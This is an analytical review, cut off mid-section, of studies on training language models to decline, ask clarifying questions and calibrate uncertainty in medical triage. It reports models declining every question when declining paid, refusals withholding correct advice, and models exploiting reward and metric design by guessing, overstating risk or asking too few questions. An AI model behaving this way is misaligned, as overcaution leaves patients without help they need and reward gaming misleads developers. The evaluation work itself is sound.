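Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses 19 points, that threshold rises to 95%. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold is 0%, and even a wild guess is worth making.

Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, it gets about 10 of those right, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the same guesses would lower its score from 60 to about 40. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the main benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical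 one that says when it is unsure. The paper recommends changing how those benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests of honesty would not outweigh them.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models typically declined less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of their answers wrong, even when the penalty for wrong answers made declining the better choice. Its conclusion that only training can fix this is too strong, because six of the seven models asked to rate pain from a transcript almost always declined when the prompt allowed it. But several of them gave a rating when the prompt demanded a number, which is a good reason to try training.

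A single penalty for all wrong answers suits medicine poorly. If the question is whether a patient has a serious disease, one of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a 1-point penalty, declining never has a higher expected score than giving the likelier answer. A model that puts the risk at 30% would answer "no". A developer could instead deduct 19 points for a missed disease and 1 for a false alarm. The model would then get the highest expected score by answering "no" below a risk of 5%, answering "yes" above 50%, and declining in between. The two reward experiments below penalise every wrong answer equally.

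### Rewarding "I don't know" on medical exam questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3 4B and IBM's Granite 3.3 2B, on about 8,000 questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options and told the models to choose it unless they were certain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and the reward for declining varied.

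Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight replies to each question, and the algorithm makes replies more likely if their reward is above the average of the eight. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning alone, as percentages of the test questions.

| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
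|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so when the reward for declining is −0.5, declining never beats guessing. Neither model declined at that reward.

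With a reward of 0.3 for declining, Granite declined every question. Keeping the few answers it gave when the reward was 0 would have raised its average score only from 0.30 to about 0.32 points per question, so it had almost no incentive to answer. A reward that suits one model can therefore lead a weaker one to decline everything.

Qwen's result at a reward of 0.3 is the best evidence that the training worked. Before training, with "I don't know" available, Qwen answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly, and declined 7.3%. Training cut right and wrong answers by 17 percentage points each, so about half of the questions Qwen newly declined were ones it would have answered correctly. The model still became more selective, because 82% of the answers it gave after training were right, compared with 71% before. At the other three rewards, Qwen gave fewer right answers than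 before training and hardly any fewer wrong ones.

The test set had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% could be off by about 10 points in either direction. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in Qwen's wrong answers, but it could explain many of the smaller differences.

### Teaching the phrase first

Reinforcement learning can reward only replies that the model already produces. Before this training, Granite declined 0.03% of the time on a set of hard maths problems. Its groups of eight replies therefore almost never included a refusal to reward, and after training it never declined.

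Jha and colleagues tried to get around this by fine-tuning the models on examples of declining to answer before the reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced the correct answers to a random 30% of the medical questions with "I don't know". In another, based on an earlier method called R-Tuning, they replaced only the answers to questions the model had got wrong before training. They report results from the second version only for Granite.

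| Model and training | Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
| Granite, reinforcement learning alone | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 50% |
| Granite, random relabelling first | −0.25 | 39.0% | 40.0% | 21.0% | 49% |
| Granite, wrong answers relabelled first | −0.25 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 51% |
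| Qwen, untrained | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 71% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning alone | 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 82% |
| Qwen, random relabelling first | 0.1 | 51.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 65% |

The last column shows whether a model declined the right questions. The randomly relabelled version of Granite declined three times as often as the untrained model, but its value in this column barely changed, so it was no better at choosing when to decline. Random labels train a model to say "I don't know" without training it to recognise which questions it can't answer. With Qwen, random relabelling reduced the number of right answers and left the number of wrong ones unchanged.

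Jha and colleagues conclude that relabelling the questions the model got wrong worked worse than random relabelling, although it should work better because those labels depend on what the model knows. They suggest that the model replied "I don't know" about 60% of the time after the fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning could not undo the damage. Their results on the maths problems support this, but the medical results don't. On the medical questions, the model declined only 8% of the time and gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than the randomly relabelled model.

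The reward for declining hardly affected how often this version of Granite declined. It declined between 4% and 8% of the medical questions whether declining lost it half a point or gained it a tenth of a point. At the higher reward, it got more answers wrong than right, so it would have scored better by declining every question.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, found a similar trade-off in three other models trained to decline. Training made them decline more of the questions they should have declined, but also more of those they could have answered. One of the three, Abstain-R1, correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined unanswerable questions equally well and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

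### Adjusting the reward to each question

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* gives the same reward for declining an easy question as for declining a hard one. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard each question is from the model's eight replies to it. The starting reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for declining. *TIAR* then adds 1 − 2*p* to the training signal for each reply that declines, where *p* is the share of attempted answers that are right. When two of six attempts are right, this adds about 0.33, and when all are right, it subtracts 1.

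The threshold remains 50%, but the model gets a stronger push when it is far from the threshold. Pan and colleagues make this adjustment after the algorithm has compared the replies, because changing the reward itself also weakened the signal for rare right answers to hard questions.

TIAR did slightly better than the fixed reward. With a Llama model, it scored higher on 17 of 31 test datasets. The score combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often its refusals are justified. The 656 training questions were about general knowledge, not medicine, and the results come from a single training run.

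### Training confidence to match errors

Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment (CURA) trains a model's uncertainty to match its errors, so that a hospital can send the uncertain cases to a clinician. It doesn't teach the model to decline. Chenyang Lu, whose laboratory developed CURA, told WashU that clinicians sometimes follow wrong predictions or reject right ones, and that a reliable measure of uncertainty could help with both.

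Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested the method on three older clinical language models. The models read discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and predicted five outcomes, such as death within seven days of leaving hospital. As with NITROGEN, the Alzheimer's model, uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted risk. Training adds this penalty to the usual one for wrong predictions:

penalty = −(1 − *a*) × log(uncertainty) − *a* × log(1 − uncertainty)

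Here *a* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gives a patient a 1% risk of death, the penalty is about 0.1 if the patient survives and about 2.5 if the patient dies. Another part of the training pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the rate of the outcome among the most similar patients, most strongly when those patients' outcomes were mixed.

For death within seven days, CURA raised BioGPT's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.892 and lowered its Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015. But only 0.88% of patients died, so predicting a 0.88% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.009. The model ranked patients well, but its predicted risks were still less accurate than that constant guess. This is probably because the training gives extra weight to the rare deaths, which inflates everyone's predicted risk.

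Wang and colleagues also measured reassuring errors directly, which few of the studies so far have done. Their "false reassurance rate" is the share of patients with the bad outcome whose predicted risk and uncertainty were both below 0.1. With BioGPT, CURA had the lowest rate of the methods tested for four of the five outcomes. Because the uncertainty is calculated from the predicted risk, only patients with a predicted risk below about 1.3% meet both limits. A model can therefore lower its rate just by overstating everyone's risk.

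None of the experiments tested missing inputs. Wang and colleagues gave the models whole summaries, excluded patients without a summary, and describe no test in which they removed facts. The method also cannot separately express that information is missing. It assigns the same uncertainty to a 5% risk based on a full summary and a 5% risk based on half of one.

### Too little knowledge or too few facts

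A model may have to decline because it lacks medical knowledge or because it lacks information about the patient, and the two problems have different remedies. If the model can't identify the right drug for a rare infection, a specialist or a better model can do so from the same description. But when the description omits how a headache began, even the best doctor can't tell whether it was a thunderclap headache until someone asks the patient.

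The exam questions that Jha and colleagues used were complete, so their experiment rewarded models for recognising gaps in their own knowledge. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested existing models on incomplete questions with a benchmark called MedAbstain. They took about 2,000 questions from two medical exam collections, had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each one without the fact that mattered most for the answer, and added an option to abstain. They did not train any models.

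Human reviewers judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of the 49 altered questions they reviewed. Models from the Qwen family abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. Removing the key fact from one set of questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 80% to 65% when it answered directly, without examples or written reasoning. It could evidently work out many answers from the remaining facts, but it never abstained and chose a wrong answer on the other 35% of questions.

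The prompt may have discouraged abstaining, because it told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it. The four GPT models also abstained on exactly 0% of questions in every version of the test, which is surprising enough that a scoring error is hard to rule out. They are also older models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Some Qwen models abstained much more when the prompt included four worked examples. Without examples, Qwen3 8B abstained on 8% of the complete questions in one set and 13% of the altered ones. With examples, it abstained on 6% and 29%. The comparison isn't fair, because only the examples for the altered questions included some in which abstaining was the right answer. The model may have copied those examples without noticing that anything was missing.

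### Whether one kind of caution carries over

Training on complete questions could help with incomplete ones if the model learns a general rule, such as "decline when no answer seems likely". Removing a key fact should make every answer less likely, so the rule would apply. But the model could instead learn to decline questions on obscure topics, because those are the ones it gets wrong. That would not help the woman with the thunderclap headache, because headaches are a familiar topic and migraine is a plausible answer.

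There is some evidence that a language model uses a shared mechanism to decline questions that lack a detail and questions about things that don't exist. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity of Qwen3 4B on pairs of nearly identical questions. Some pairs involved a missing detail, such as which "Casino Royale" film the question meant, and others involved a novel that doesn't exist. For each kind, they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity that separates questions the model should decline from those it should answer. Pushing the activity along one direction also changed how often the model declined questions of the other kind.

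This suggests that the two kinds of caution partly overlap. But the push also made the model decline more questions it could have answered, so the overlap may be a general readiness to refuse. Increasing that readiness would make a model decline more incomplete cases without making it better at recognising them.

Evidence from training is less encouraging. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to decline questions about dates and times, then tested them on other subjects. Fine-tuning on examples partly carried over to those subjects, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research that also found poor transfer between subjects, and other studies in which fine-tuning made models worse at declining.

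Pan and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model trained to decline when it lacks knowledge also declines when the question lacks facts. All their training questions had answers, but one of their tests used maths problems that lacked necessary information. The Llama model trained with TIAR declined 64% of these problems, and the one trained with the fixed reward declined 66%. The Qwen models declined about 98% with either method. Pan and colleagues give no results for the untrained models, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to these rates.

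A fairly simple direct test would be to train one copy of a model on complete medical questions and another on questions with a key fact removed, then give both copies new questions of each kind. None of these papers reports this test with medical questions.

Developers can also train a model on incomplete questions from the start instead of relying on transfer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses many maths problems that were made unanswerable, and trains the model to decline and then name the missing information or ask for it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model for ending its reasoning soon after it detects that something is missing. Neither paper shows that a model would detect a missing symptom, which is often harder to spot than a missing number in a maths problem.

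### What a patient does after a refusal

In these experiments, the developer chooses the reward for declining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats that reward as the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question to someone else. Declining can therefore be worth a lot in a hospital, where a clinician may review the case, but less at home, where a person who reads "I don't know" may do nothing further.

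Training a chatbot to decline whenever it is unsure can reduce the number of people who get care, because the chatbot may also stop giving correct advice. Suppose 100 people with a dangerous condition consult a chatbot, which correctly sends 50 of them to hospital and wrongly reassures the other 50. If 80% of those sent to hospital go, and 10% of those reassured go anyway, 45 people get care. Developers then train the chatbot to decline whenever it is unsure, and it declines all 100 cases. If 20% of people go to hospital after a bare refusal, only 20 get care, even though the chatbot no longer gives any wrong answers. Pan and colleagues warn of this risk, noting that a model may refuse to answer although it has life-saving knowledge.

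If the chatbot, with each refusal, also told the person to go to hospital because it could not rule out an emergency, and 80% followed that advice, 80 would get care. The chatbot can give this advice without a diagnosis, as long as the risk is above the action threshold.

A test that only counts refusals gives these replies the same score. The reviewers of MedAbstain's questions counted a clinician as abstaining for deferring the decision, asking for more information or ordering tests. All three keep the patient in care, but a model that selects "abstain" does none of them. Developers could reduce this problem by rewarding a refusal only when it includes how soon and where the patient should seek care.

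## Training a language model to ask for what is missing

When a chatbot declines to answer because a detail is missing, such as how a headache began, it could often get that detail by asking the patient. Several teams have trained models to ask questions, and others have tried prompting them to do so. Both approaches need a way to distinguish useful questions from ones that only take up the patient's time.

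### What a question is worth

A question is useful when its answer could change what happens next. Its value is the average improvement in the best action once the answer is known:

value = expected loss of the best action now − Σ P(answer) × expected loss of the best action after that answer

The value of asking a question can't be negative before subtracting the burden of asking, because the software can always ignore the answer. In the earlier headache example, asking whether the pain peaked within seconds cut the expected loss from 0.99 to 0.44 units, so the question was worth 0.55 units, where one unit is the loss from one needless scan.

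A question is useless if every possible answer leads to the same action. For example, the hypothetical intensive-care patient with no bilirubin result had a SOFA-2 total between 5 and 9. If the unit acts on any total of 4 or more, the bilirubin result can't change what it does. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models recognise such cases. A model reads an incomplete case and answers that the patient meets a clinical criterion, doesn't meet it, or can't be classified. The last answer is right only if the missing information could change the classification. If meeting the criterion calls for treatment, a wrong "not met" would be a reassuring error.

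The question that removes the most uncertainty may not be the most valuable one. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that their chest hurts, of whom 490 have a strained muscle, 490 have acid reflux and 20 are having a heart attack. If a needless trip to the emergency department counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed heart attack as 99, the chatbot should send anyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 1%. Before it asks any questions, everyone's risk is 2%, so it should send them all, which causes 980 units of harm.

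The chatbot could first ask whether the pain gets worse after meals. Suppose everyone with reflux says yes, everyone with a strained muscle says no, and the people having heart attacks split evenly. The chatbot could instead ask whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw. Suppose 16 of the people having heart attacks and 84 of the others say yes. The table gives the uncertainty about the three diagnoses as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

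| Question | Entropy removed | Heart attack risk after "yes" / "no" | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it worse after meals? | 0.98 bits | 2% / 2% | 0 |
| Does it spread to your arm or jaw? | 0.04 bits | 16% / 0.4% | 0.5 units |

The answer to the first question nearly settles whether a person has reflux or a strain, but everyone still has to go to hospital. The answer to the second reveals little about most people's diagnosis, but it lets 896 of them avoid a needless trip. If the developer measured only uncertainty about whether the person is having a heart attack, the second question would also remove more uncertainty than the first.

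The second question also causes reassuring errors. Sending everyone to hospital missed no heart attacks, whereas the chatbot now sends home four people who are having one. The trade-off is worthwhile with these weights, but reporting only the average benefit would hide these four missed heart attacks.

### Learning from what pharmacists asked

Developers rarely know all the probabilities this calculation needs, but they may have records of what experts asked. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba use such records in *Grounded in Reality*. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, trains a model on real conversations between pharmacists and patients.

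The method cuts each conversation after every message from the patient. At each cut, a second language model lists the important facts that the patient gave later in the conversation. Suppose a patient writes that they have a cough, and the pharmacist then finds out that it has lasted two weeks and brings up yellow phlegm. After the first message, the list contains both facts. Once the patient has given them, the list is empty and the right decision is to stop asking questions.

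At each cut, the model in training writes a question and decides whether to continue or stop. Apart from an adjustment for matters such as format and length, its reward is

reward = *S* × (1 + β × *Q*)

*S* is 1 if the model's decision to continue or stop matches the pharmacist's, and 0 otherwise. *Q* is 1 for a question that precisely targets a fact on the list, 0.5 for a relevant but less precise question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. If β is 1, a precise question earns 2 points when the pharmacist still needed information and 0 when the pharmacist already had enough. The model can ask for the facts in any order, so it doesn't have to copy the pharmacist's next sentence. Training uses GRPO, the same form of reinforcement learning that Jha and colleagues used to reward models for declining.

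Wei and colleagues trained on 1,600 conversations and tested on 400. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained to copy the pharmacist's next message | Learn-to-Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a precise question when more information was needed | 13% | 8% | 41% |
| Continued when more information was needed | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Stopped when the pharmacist had enough | 16% | 74% | 93% |

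The model improved most at stopping, which it had rarely done before. Its questions also improved, though most still missed the facts the pharmacist went on to collect. Both parts of the reward were necessary. Without the reward for stopping at the right time, the model stopped in only 2% of the cases where it should have, and without the reward for good questions, only 19% of its questions were precise.

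The offline tests did not measure under-triage. The closest measure was the share of premature stops, in the second row, which training raised from 2% to 6%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it fell slightly, from 8% to 7%. These figures don't show how often the model stopped before it found out about a danger.

Alibaba then put a 32-billion-parameter version, trained on over 100 times as much data, into an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of people a day. In a four-week trial, it collected complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions were good by the company's measure. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as past conversations with a human-run service.

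Wei and colleagues describe this as better than human performance, but a purchase is a poor measure of safety. Someone who has coughed up blood should see a doctor, and an assistant that refers them to one loses a sale. The reported trial results don't show how often the service recommended a medicine to someone who needed medical care. Wei and colleagues also compare the new model's purchase figure with past results from the human service, not with results from users who got the older model during the trial.

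The reward also doesn't cover some safety questions. Wei and colleagues keep very general facts, such as whether the patient is pregnant, off the target lists so that the model can't earn easy rewards by asking about them in every conversation. But pharmacists ask about pregnancy so often because some medicines are dangerous during it. A service could cover such questions with a fixed form and leave the model to choose the rest.

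A model trained this way also learns the experts' omissions. The pharmacists usually finished within three to five turns, and if they never asked about allergies, the reward gives the model no reason to ask either. Wei and colleagues suggest penalising any conversation in which the model never asks a critical safety question.

Another remedy is to take the questions from clinical guidelines, as Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Baidu do in *Dr. Assistant*. They had language models and doctors turn guidelines into lists of the evidence to gather for symptoms such as fever, then generated practice conversations from the lists. The model's reward is higher when its reasoning and question resemble the reference conversation, and lower when it brings up information or diagnoses that aren't in the guideline. After five rounds of questions, the model's suspected diagnoses covered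 the true ones better than Gemini 3 Pro's did (0.507 against 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1). This score doesn't show whether the model recognised emergencies.

### Rewarding the outcome or each question

Developers who lack good records can let a model practise on simulated patients and reward it for how each case turns out. Murphy and Saenz (2026) tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. They built three simulators: one for deciding whether to renew a prescription, one for assessing chest or abdominal pain, and one for choosing the intensity of anticoagulant treatment.

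Each simulated patient has a hidden level of risk and up to 18 findings that are present or absent. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, asks about one finding at a time and then commits to an action. The action earns points that depend on the hidden risk, and each question deducts 0.03 points. Because Murphy and Saenz set all the probabilities, they could calculate the ideal strategy, which is to keep asking only while the expected gain from another question is more than the 0.03 points it deducts.

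They compared two main rewards. The first counts only the outcome, which is the points for the final action minus a penalty for the questions. The second adds a training bonus for each answer that reduces uncertainty, measured by entropy, about the hidden risk. Another version trains questioning and deciding in separate phases. All versions were tested the same way, without the bonus. These are the results for chest and abdominal pain.

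| Training | Average score, 60 patients | Average score, 2 high-risk patients | Moderate-risk patients with a near-ideal attempt | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Bonus for each informative question | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The fourth column counts patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came close to the ideal score, so it measures what a model can achieve rather than its usual performance.

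Training with the outcome reward raised the model's average score by 0.034 points, but the model asked fewer questions. The ideal strategy asks about 3.9 questions. About 0.02 points of the gain came from smaller penalties for asking questions. In one simulated emergency with abdominal pain, the ideal strategy asked about four findings, chose emergency treatment, and scored 0.83. The model trained on outcomes most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which scored 0.17.

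That is under-triage, and it shows how stopping too early can lead to an unsafe action. Murphy and Saenz report high-risk patients separately, so their study comes closer to measuring reassuring errors than the other training studies here. But the test included only two of them, and the score combines the harm of a wrong action with the burden of asking questions. The improvement in the 35 moderate-risk patients is better evidence that the bonus helped. Even with the bonus, the model asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions about the high-risk patients.

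The prescription task gave more worrying results. Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on examples of careful questioning. It then scored 0.195 on the seven high-risk patients and asked an average of 2.8 questions. Further training with the outcome reward raised the overall score from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut the high-risk score to 0.032 and the average number of questions to 1.3. The bonus hardly helped, since the high-risk score still fell to 0.043. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have preferred the less careful models.

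A larger bonus can make a model ask too much. In the anticoagulant task, a useful question typically reduced entropy by 0.33 units. At a bonus weight of 0.1, this earned 0.033 points, slightly more than the penalty for asking, and the model asked 2.7 questions, close to the ideal. At a weight of 0.03 it asked 1.2, and at 0.2 it asked 4.1, because each useful question then earned about twice its penalty. Training in separate phases also made the model ask too much in the pain task. At one point, the share of low-risk patients with a near-ideal attempt had fallen to 4%, because the model kept investigating people who needed no further questions.

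Training also failed to restore a skill that was missing from the earlier examples. When Murphy and Saenz left out most of the high-risk examples, the model scored well overall but −0.285 on high-risk patients. Reinforcement learning with the bonus raised this to 0.092, which is still poor. The model became better at avoiding the worst actions, but the share of high-risk patients with a near-ideal attempt fell from 100% to 14%.

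The findings come from one small model. Murphy and Saenz repeated only one comparison with different random starts, the one between the outcome reward and the bonus in the pain task. They chose the points for each action themselves, and clinical experts did not validate them. They acknowledge that a drop in entropy isn't the same as a better decision, and propose rewarding the chance that an answer changes the best action. Their bonus avoids part of the problem in the chest-pain example, because in two of the tasks it measures uncertainty about the patient's level of risk, not about which disease they have.

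### Rewards for useful tests

A model can also ask for a test result. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. The model sees the patient's history and examination and then orders tests. If the case report contains the result, the model receives it. Otherwise, it receives a message that the test is unavailable.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on examples from two other models, without using rewards. They kept the stretches of those examples in which the leading diagnosis moved towards the right one. In a review of 100 cases, a clinician who didn't know which model was which judged 18.4% of the trained model's tests redundant, compared with 49.1% before training.

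In a later extension, Hsu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Their reward gives credit for a test only if the model's leading diagnosis is no further from the correct diagnosis afterwards. They measure this distance by counting the links between the two diseases in a medical database. If the reward simply counted how many of the ordered tests appear in the case report, the model could earn points by reproducing the report's list, which may include tests that contributed nothing to the diagnosis.

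Suppose a report contains four tests and the model orders three, two of which are in the report. The report and the model's orders include five different tests in all, so the simple reward is 2/5. If the model's diagnosis gets worse after one of the two matching tests, the reward falls to 1/5. Lowering the reward in this way cut the share of tests followed by a worse diagnosis from 15.2% with the simple reward to 4.6%. Some decrease was likely because the reward directly discourages such tests. Supervised examples and reinforcement learning together raised the share of correct diagnoses from 46% to 77% on one set of cases and from 45% to 73% on another.

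The rule can still give credit for a test that changes nothing, if the report includes that test. It also rewards progress towards the right diagnosis whether or not it affects treatment, much like the question about meals. The main results cover diagnoses and choice of tests, not under-triage.

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *TrustMed-RL*, where a correct diagnosis earns its full reward only if the model has obtained the evidence. For patients with images on file, the reward is

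0.10 + 0.90 × √(share of the available imaging reports obtained)

A correct guess with no reports earns a reward of 0.10, and the same diagnosis with one report out of four earns 0.55. This discourages the model from stopping too early, but it also rewards requests for reports that could not change the diagnosis. The trained model was right in 37.1% of 2,500 rare-disease cases, 12.4 percentage points more than before reinforcement learning. In 32.5% of cases, it made the right diagnosis and obtained at least half of the available test findings, so about one in eight of its correct diagnoses rested on less than half of those findings. These headline results do not measure whether the model treated a dangerous illness as harmless.

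### Questions that miss the gap

In theory, asking for missing information can't make the best available decision worse, because the software can ignore the answer. But language models can do worse when they ask. MediQ, a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues, removed information from medical exam questions so that a model had to ask for it. Prompting models to ask questions could lower their accuracy by up to 11.3%. The models are now old, and the benchmark measured correct exam answers, not under-triage. It still showed that asking helps little if the model asks the wrong question or misuses the answer.

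Han, Young and colleagues (2026) separate these skills in *PSEBench*. Models read a hospital incident report and decide whether Minnesota's rules require the hospital to report the incident to the state. In 1,362 of the 5,074 cases, the report lacks a fact needed for the decision, which the model can request from a simulated records system. The table covers those cases. The targeting score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a model's questions match the missing facts.

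| Model | Asked nothing | Targeting score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 77.4 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 77.3 | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 24.6 | 43.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 99.7% | 37.5 (about 4 cases) | 38.0% |

Llama asked about as often as GPT-5.5 but rarely about the right fact. Its scores also imply that only about a third of the cases in which it asked were missing a decisive fact. Such cases made up 27% of the benchmark, so its choice of when to ask was barely better than random. A test that counted only how often a model asks would have rated it about as highly as GPT-5.5.

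MedGemma and two other medical models almost never asked for missing information. Han and colleagues suggest that medical training favours confident answers given in a single reply. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the models before and after that training.

PSEBench didn't measure under-triage because it doesn't concern the urgency of a patient's illness. The nearest equivalent would be dismissing an incident that the hospital must report. Han and colleagues include such errors in their accuracy figures but don't report them separately in the main results. They do break down the answers for the 257 cases in which the rules themselves were ambiguous and the right answer was "uncertain". Most wrong answers in these cases were "reportable", which is the cautious error.

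BODHI gets a model to ask more questions without training it. Sebastián Andrés Cajas Ordoñez, Leo Anthony Celi and colleagues designed it to make AI systems show curiosity and humility, according to MIT News. It prompts the model twice, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*. In the first pass, the model estimates its own uncertainty, identifies missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any warning signs. In the second, it uses this analysis to write the reply. If the case is complex and the model's confidence is low, the reply should refer the case to a human expert.

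The team tested BODHI on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 mini, without / with BODHI | GPT-4o mini, without / with BODHI |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that asked for more information | 7.8% / 97.3% | 0% / 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% / 19.1% | 0.0% / 2.2% |

The first prompt tells the model to write one or two questions for every case, so a question rate of 97.3% doesn't show that the model noticed what was missing. GPT-4o mini went from never asking to asking in nearly three-quarters of its replies, but its overall quality hardly improved. GPT-4.1 mini improved much more, so the same procedure can help one model much more than another. Both models' communication scores fell by about 12 percentage points. The team argues that the benchmark may penalise replies for hedging and asking questions, even when this makes them safer.

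The project's page, *BODHI Framework*, calls the results preliminary. It reports how often the models asked questions, how much they hedged and how good the replies were overall, but not whether fewer replies underestimated an emergency. With the short instruction in CARE-Bench, a simpler prompt with a similar aim, models still got two-thirds of the underspecified steps wrong.

### A structured interview with real patients

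The best evidence that asking helps comes from a Google study. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app to discuss their symptoms with a version of Gemini. It randomly assigned each person to a model given one of five sets of instructions, with no further training.

| Version | How the conversation worked |
|---|---|
| User-guided | The model kept to health topics but had no instruction to interview the person |
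| Fixed questions | It asked a standard set of medical history questions |
| Flexible questions | It could skip standard questions that didn't apply |
| Own questions, running list | It chose its own questions and updated the possible diagnoses after each answer |
| Own questions, final list | It chose its own questions and gave the possible diagnoses only at the end |

An answer counted as correct if the model's top five diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the person. All four interviews were more accurate than the user-guided conversation, on average by 27.6%. The two versions with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two with the model's own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

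Letting the model choose its own questions therefore had no measurable benefit. A standard list covers when a symptom began, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse, which may be most of what matters for everyday illnesses. The underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was old by the time the study ended in April 2026, and a newer or specially trained one might choose better questions. But any team that trains a model to ask questions should compare it with a fixed list, which takes very little work to build.

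These results don't necessarily contradict MediQ's. SymptomAI's instructions required an interview, so the model didn't have to detect on its own that information was missing. The model was also newer, and it interviewed real people about their own illnesses, whereas MediQ used a program that revealed parts of an exam question.

Breda and colleagues also gave clinicians transcripts of 517 conversations. The odds that the correct diagnosis was among the top five were 2.56 times as high for SymptomAI as for a clinician. The clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, so the comparison shows how well each interpreted the answers, not who would conduct the better interview.

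The comparison of the five versions measured diagnostic accuracy, not under-triage. A list of five possible diagnoses can include a heart attack without making clear that the person should call an ambulance. Better interviews should make emergencies easier to recognise, but that needs to be measured separately.

Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, either at the start or two weeks later, and the accuracy figures depend on them. Breda and colleagues found that these people were similar to the rest in age, sex and weight, and roughly similar in type of illness. But the illnesses of those without a diagnosis are known only from SymptomAI's conclusions. Someone wrongly reassured by the conversation would have had less reason to see a doctor, and so would be less likely to have a diagnosis that could reveal the error.

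## What cautious handling of missing data costs in a clinic

Cautious software sends more people for tests, referrals and urgent care, which makes other patients wait longer in a busy clinic. Emergency departments are a good place to measure these effects because their staff already sort patients on partial information. A triage nurse has a few minutes to decide who can wait, based on some vital signs and whatever the patient says.

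### Nurses' errors in 5.3 million visits

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) audited 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Kaiser Permanente, a hospital operator and health insurer, runs all 21. Nurses rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level I is the most urgent.

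The team compared each rating with the care the patient later received. For example, a level III patient who later needed a ventilator counted as under-triaged. A level II or III patient counted as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids.

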